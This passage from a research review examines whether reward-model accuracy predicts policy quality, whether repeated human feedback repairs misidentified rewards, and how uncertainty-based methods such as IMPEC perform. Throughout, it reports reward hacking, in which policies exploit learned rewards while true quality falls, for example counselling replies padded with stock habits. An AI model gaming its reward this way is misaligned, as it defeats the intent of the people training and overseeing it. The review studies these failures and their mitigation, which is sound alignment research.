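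The results differed when Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning, training policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Policies trained on reward models with very low benchmark scores were weaker, but those trained on reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 were about equally good. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when the reward model and policy came from different families of language models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a good policy. Their test may understate the harm because they reported each policy at its best point during training, which hides any later decline.

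In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a sharper failure of accuracy to predict policy quality, using two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy, the learned reward rose steadily, but the policy's quality kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, such as praising an answer's bullet points when what mattered was its sympathy. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 40%.

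Lai and colleagues therefore propose counting a verdict only when the reasons are sound as well. Over seven reward models, this stricter score had a much higher correlation with policy quality than plain accuracy did. The table also gives the correlations without RRM-32B, recalculated from the published scores:

| Correlation with policy quality | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
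| Accuracy, all seven | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy with sound reasons, all seven | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy with sound reasons, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

One reward model accounts for most of accuracy's apparent failure to predict policy quality. Accuracy predicted quality fairly well among the other six, but it did not identify the one that failed. This is the pattern to expect if accuracy measures general competence but misses particular spurious features. However, the sample included only seven reward models, and two of them were trained to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged the other reasons against them.

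Even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the bound tenfold. In their experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the policy more slowly than several inaccurate ones. This differs from misidentification because the reward model ranks answers correctly and longer training helps. With the inaccurate models, longer training could eventually make the policy worse.

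In the same experiment, which of two reward models was more accurate depended on the answers used to test them. One had been trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers, and the other on a public dataset of other models' answers. The first ranked more pairs of the policy's answers correctly (66.0% against 58.7%), but the second did better on pairs from the public dataset (76.2% against 63.0%). Someone using a benchmark built from the public data would choose the second, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained on other models' answers produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while the true one falls.

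Predicting policy performance is even harder when users have different preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation between benchmark results and the performance of policies trained with PPO was 0.37 for the new benchmark and at most 0.14 for two older ones. Even for best-of-N selection, the new benchmark's correlation was only 0.26.

### An experiment that could settle the question

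No study has yet varied the reward model, the test data and the strength of optimisation together. Malik and colleagues compared many reward models but reported only the best point of each training run. Bakshi and Bose varied the strength of a planner's search, but they had too few reward models to measure how well accuracy predicts the result.

A decisive experiment needs a true reward that the researchers can consult. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set-up for text in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators and smaller reward models learn from its answers. For robots, a simulator can provide the true reward. The researchers would train perhaps 20 reward models, ranging in accuracy from poor to nearly perfect, and plant a known spurious feature in the training data of half of them.

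They would score every reward model on both ordinary held-out data and deliberately shifted data. The shifted set could include examples with the planted feature reversed, near misses such as opening the wrong drawer, and states reached by policies trained on other reward models. They would then optimise a policy against each reward model at several strengths, both from scratch and from a pretrained policy, and record the true reward throughout training.

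If the disagreement comes mainly from the range of reward models, held-out accuracy will predict the resulting policy well across all 20 models but poorly among the best few, at every strength of optimisation. If it comes from distribution shift, held-out accuracy will predict well under weak optimisation and worse as optimisation gets stronger, especially for policies trained from scratch, while accuracy on the shifted data should remain more predictive. If neither accuracy predicts well under strong optimisation, the shifted data do not cover the states that the policies reached. Testing all 20 models at four strengths and from two starting points, with five runs of each combination, would take 800 training runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

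## Does feedback on the policy's own behaviour repair the reward?

The Reacher arm learned to spin because nobody had compared fast spinning with reaching, a comparison that anyone watching the trained arm could have made in seconds. Some researchers therefore treat misidentification as a problem of outdated data. They label the policy's current behaviour, refit the reward, train the policy further and repeat. If this is enough, nobody needs an invariance penalty or a list of relevant features. Sceptics reply that the resulting reward may work only for one policy in one environment.

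### How the loop corrects an error

Suppose the box reward gives size a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 3, and the storeroom holds a large blue box and a small red one. The robot usually fetches the small red box but occasionally fetches the large blue one while exploring. A person who compares one attempt of each kind prefers the large blue box. When the reward is fitted to equal numbers of old and new pairs, the best weight for colour is zero, as it was with Peng and colleagues' swapped pairs. The policy tends to produce outcomes that the reward overrates, so the annotator sees the mistake.

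An underrated outcome doesn't get this attention, because the policy avoids it. Feedback also corrects little when the policy already behaves well. If the storeroom holds a large red box too, the trained robot fetches it every time, so both clips in a new pair show the same thing and comparing them doesn't correct the weight on colour.

In early work, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also collected comparisons during training, on nine games, using policies that had first learned from human demonstrations. With the full schedule of 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 during training, the policies beat imitation alone in most games. But these scores come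 from policies trained alongside the reward, which is the easiest test of a reward.

### Four rounds of new comparisons

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the loop. It used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model selected the better answer in each pair. A new small reward model learned from these choices, and PPO then trained a policy on that model's rewards.

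After one round, policies that had moved far from the starting model (a KL divergence above about 200) had negative true scores. After four rounds, every way of combining the comparisons kept the true score positive at that distance. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed, but gains diminished after the third round and a small gap remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, so part of the improvement came from having more data. But versions that kept the amount of data constant also did substantially better than the first round, which suggests that comparisons of recent answers help even without more data. The simulated annotator was more consistent than people are, and the policy had only 410 million parameters.

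A better reward did not always fix a policy damaged by an earlier reward. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original model in every round. When they instead continued training the previous round's policy, its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to the policy's falling entropy, which left its answers too similar for training to have much to select from.

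### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used a stricter test. They ran the usual loop with one policy, the sampler, then froze the finished reward and trained a new policy, the relearner, on it from scratch.

In the HalfCheetah running task, the researchers learned the reward from 2,000 synthetic comparisons collected over 50 rounds. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. More sampler training made the sampler run better but the relearners run worse.

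After eight million steps of training, nearly all the sampler's clips showed good running, whereas after one million they covered the range from poor to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that this difference explains the result. A new policy begins by flailing, so it needs a reward that distinguishes bad movements from slightly better ones, and the long-trained sampler had supplied few such comparisons. This hypothesis would also explain why restarting the policy worked for Wolf and colleagues, whose pooled data still contained the starting model's answers.

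A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outside half, and the network sometimes assigned high rewards to squares there. With a single network as the reward, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, all the relearners did at least as well as their samplers. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation would not have revealed the difference.

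A rough calculation shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose a network's errors on 200 unvisited squares are independent, and an overestimate of more than two standard deviations makes a square look better than the true goal. A single network then has a 99% chance of at least one such square. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt5$, and the chance falls below 0.1%. Averaging can't remove an error that all five networks share.

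Relearning does not always fail. In a smaller grid, longer sampler training did not clearly harm relearners, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward eventually grew. McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who only needs a policy for the training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward, but they argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward.

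### Two attempts to rescue a misidentified reward

Tien and colleagues tried both keeping the policy near the data and extending the data to wherever the policy went. For the first, they subtracted the output of the classifier behind their KL estimate from the reward:

$$r'(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,\ell(s,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's log-odds that a state and action came from the policy. Tien and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The penalty made performance worse, which they attribute to the extra freedom it gave the policy. The policy could find new behaviour that the fixed classifier misclassified as training data. For such behaviour $\ell$ is negative, so the penalty increases the reward.

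In the second attempt, they started with a reward and a policy trained on the original comparisons. In each round, they recorded ten episodes from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one new episode, and trained the reward and the policy further. Even with their smallest collection, which had 40 old episodes, this would add 445 comparisons per round. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

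This is some evidence against the view that fresh labels are enough, but Tien and colleagues call the trial preliminary. It also continued training a policy that was already exploiting the reward, and Wolf and colleagues found such policies hard to recover. A trial that retrained the policy from scratch after each refit of the reward would show whether the reward itself had stayed wrong.

### Exploits that return in new forms

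Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested the repair at a larger scale in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The learned reward kept rising, but scores on an external counselling benchmark rose and then fell. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

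The researchers had a list of such habits and recorded replies that showed them, so they tried to retrain the reward model against them. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair contained two replies to the same patient, one with none of the listed habits and one with at least one. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined, mostly because of habits not on the list.

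This shows that one round of targeted correction may achieve little. It is weaker evidence against repeated human feedback, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. A language model had identified the habits, and the preferred reply also had to be in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores. The new data could therefore reinforce any fault that the language model missed.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and proposes at most one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list, and the policy receives

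$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties that apply. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggers it. The table gives benchmark scores at each run's best point and averaged over the last quarter of training:

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Story writing, best | Story writing, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
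| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With updated penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The updated penalties succeeded where Tien and colleagues' fixed classifier failed, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. This approach leaves the reward model unchanged, so anyone who reuses the model needs new penalties. It also depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as a bad habit, and can only respond to behaviour the policy already shows.

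Other methods from 2026 update the reward model itself at every step. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) refits it on groups of answers from the current policy, a procedure the paper calls self-supervised. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to write critiques, and a second model scores them. As the critiques change during training, the method refits the scoring model on examples with human feedback, then uses it to score the rest.

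If the new labels come from the reward model itself, it can adapt to new kinds of answer without learning more about what people want. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and evaluator that adapt to each other without outside information can converge on the same blind spots. They cite an experiment in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

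### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

Random pairs from a good policy are often uninformative, but selecting pairs where the reward is uncertain did not reliably help in two studies. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and selected pairs on which the networks disagreed, which made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found this no better than random selection, and slower.

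Chen and colleagues studied which questions to ask when the episodes are already recorded and the policy cannot gather more. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six tasks with three kinds of spurious cue: the calm water described earlier, the position of the goal, and colour. In the colour task, the agent must fetch a key. Most keys in training are yellow and most other objects are not, but in testing any object can be any colour. In the position and colour tasks, 90% of the training environments follow the spurious pattern. Poor episodes make up at most 10% of each dataset, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences.

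Their method, IMPEC, keeps a list of episodes ranked from best to worst. The reward is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights $\theta$ instead of one fixed set. For each unranked episode $\xi$, the program estimates how much learning its rank $\psi$ in the list $T$ would reduce uncertainty about the weights:

$$I = H(\theta \mid T, \xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi, T, \xi)$$

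$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In practice, the program draws ten sets of weights and picks the episode whose predicted rank differs most between them. In the box example, a network that relies on size would rank the large blue box high and one that relies on colour would rank it low, so the program would pick it for feedback.

IMPEC then assumes that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This lets it place a new episode in a ranked list of 29 others with at most five questions, by comparing it first with the middle episode and halving the remaining list after each answer. The episode's position implies 29 comparisons, so one wrong answer can make many of them wrong. If the new episode is the best but the annotator first ranks it below the middle one, at least 15 of the 29 are wrong. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and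 cite sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

The table shows average true returns and standard deviations over five runs. Both methods used the same number of questions. The last column gives the p-value for IMPEC's advantage.

| Task | Spurious cue | Standard learning | IMPEC | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
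| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | Usual position of the goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch the key | Yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to the door | Usual wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

IMPEC probably helps when the cue is calm water, but only one of the six differences is significant at the 5% level. On the lava task, standard learning needed ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC. In a test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and standard learning six times. Choosing single pairs by information gain, without a ranked list, also failed six times, so information gain helped in this test only when combined with ranking.

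Researchers can also use uncertainty to adjust the policy's reward. Wolf and colleagues tried giving the policy the lowest score from any of the reward models trained so far, so that an answer had to satisfy all of them. They also tried the average score. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the average brought no significant gain over using the latest model alone. With 160 million, both methods approached the results of pooling all the comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that combining reward models improves robustness under distribution shift but leaves some exploitable blind spots.

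### Errors that appear only after deployment

Feedback during training can expose an error in the reward only if the policy acts on that error during training. It can expose the spinning arm and the spoon behind the patient's head, because optimization alone produced them. It can't expose an error that appears only when the dynamics change after deployment. At the junction, more rounds of feedback would only add more left turns while the charger stays on the left. More labels from the original game would not have corrected the grid-world reward that Michaud and colleagues examined either, because it already closely matched the true reward in that game.

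Some errors in a learned reward persist even when everyone can see them. In the Feeding task, for example, marking every spill as a failure would not help if the reward function lacked the food inputs. Fixing the error requires a new sensor or feature.

Once the charger has moved, a single wrong trip reveals the mistake, and feedback can correct it if someone is watching and the trip does no serious harm. A delivery robot that arrives at a cupboard can try again, but a feeding robot may injure someone the first time. Under the identifiability view, engineers should move the charger during training to find such errors earlier. They can also ask people about situations that have not happened. McKinney and colleagues describe a method by Reddy and colleagues that generates hypothetical trajectories from a learned model of the environment and asks people to judge them. These trajectories can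 include states that no policy has visited, but only if the model can generate them, and a model learned while the charger stood on the left has no data that would lead it to put the charger on the right.
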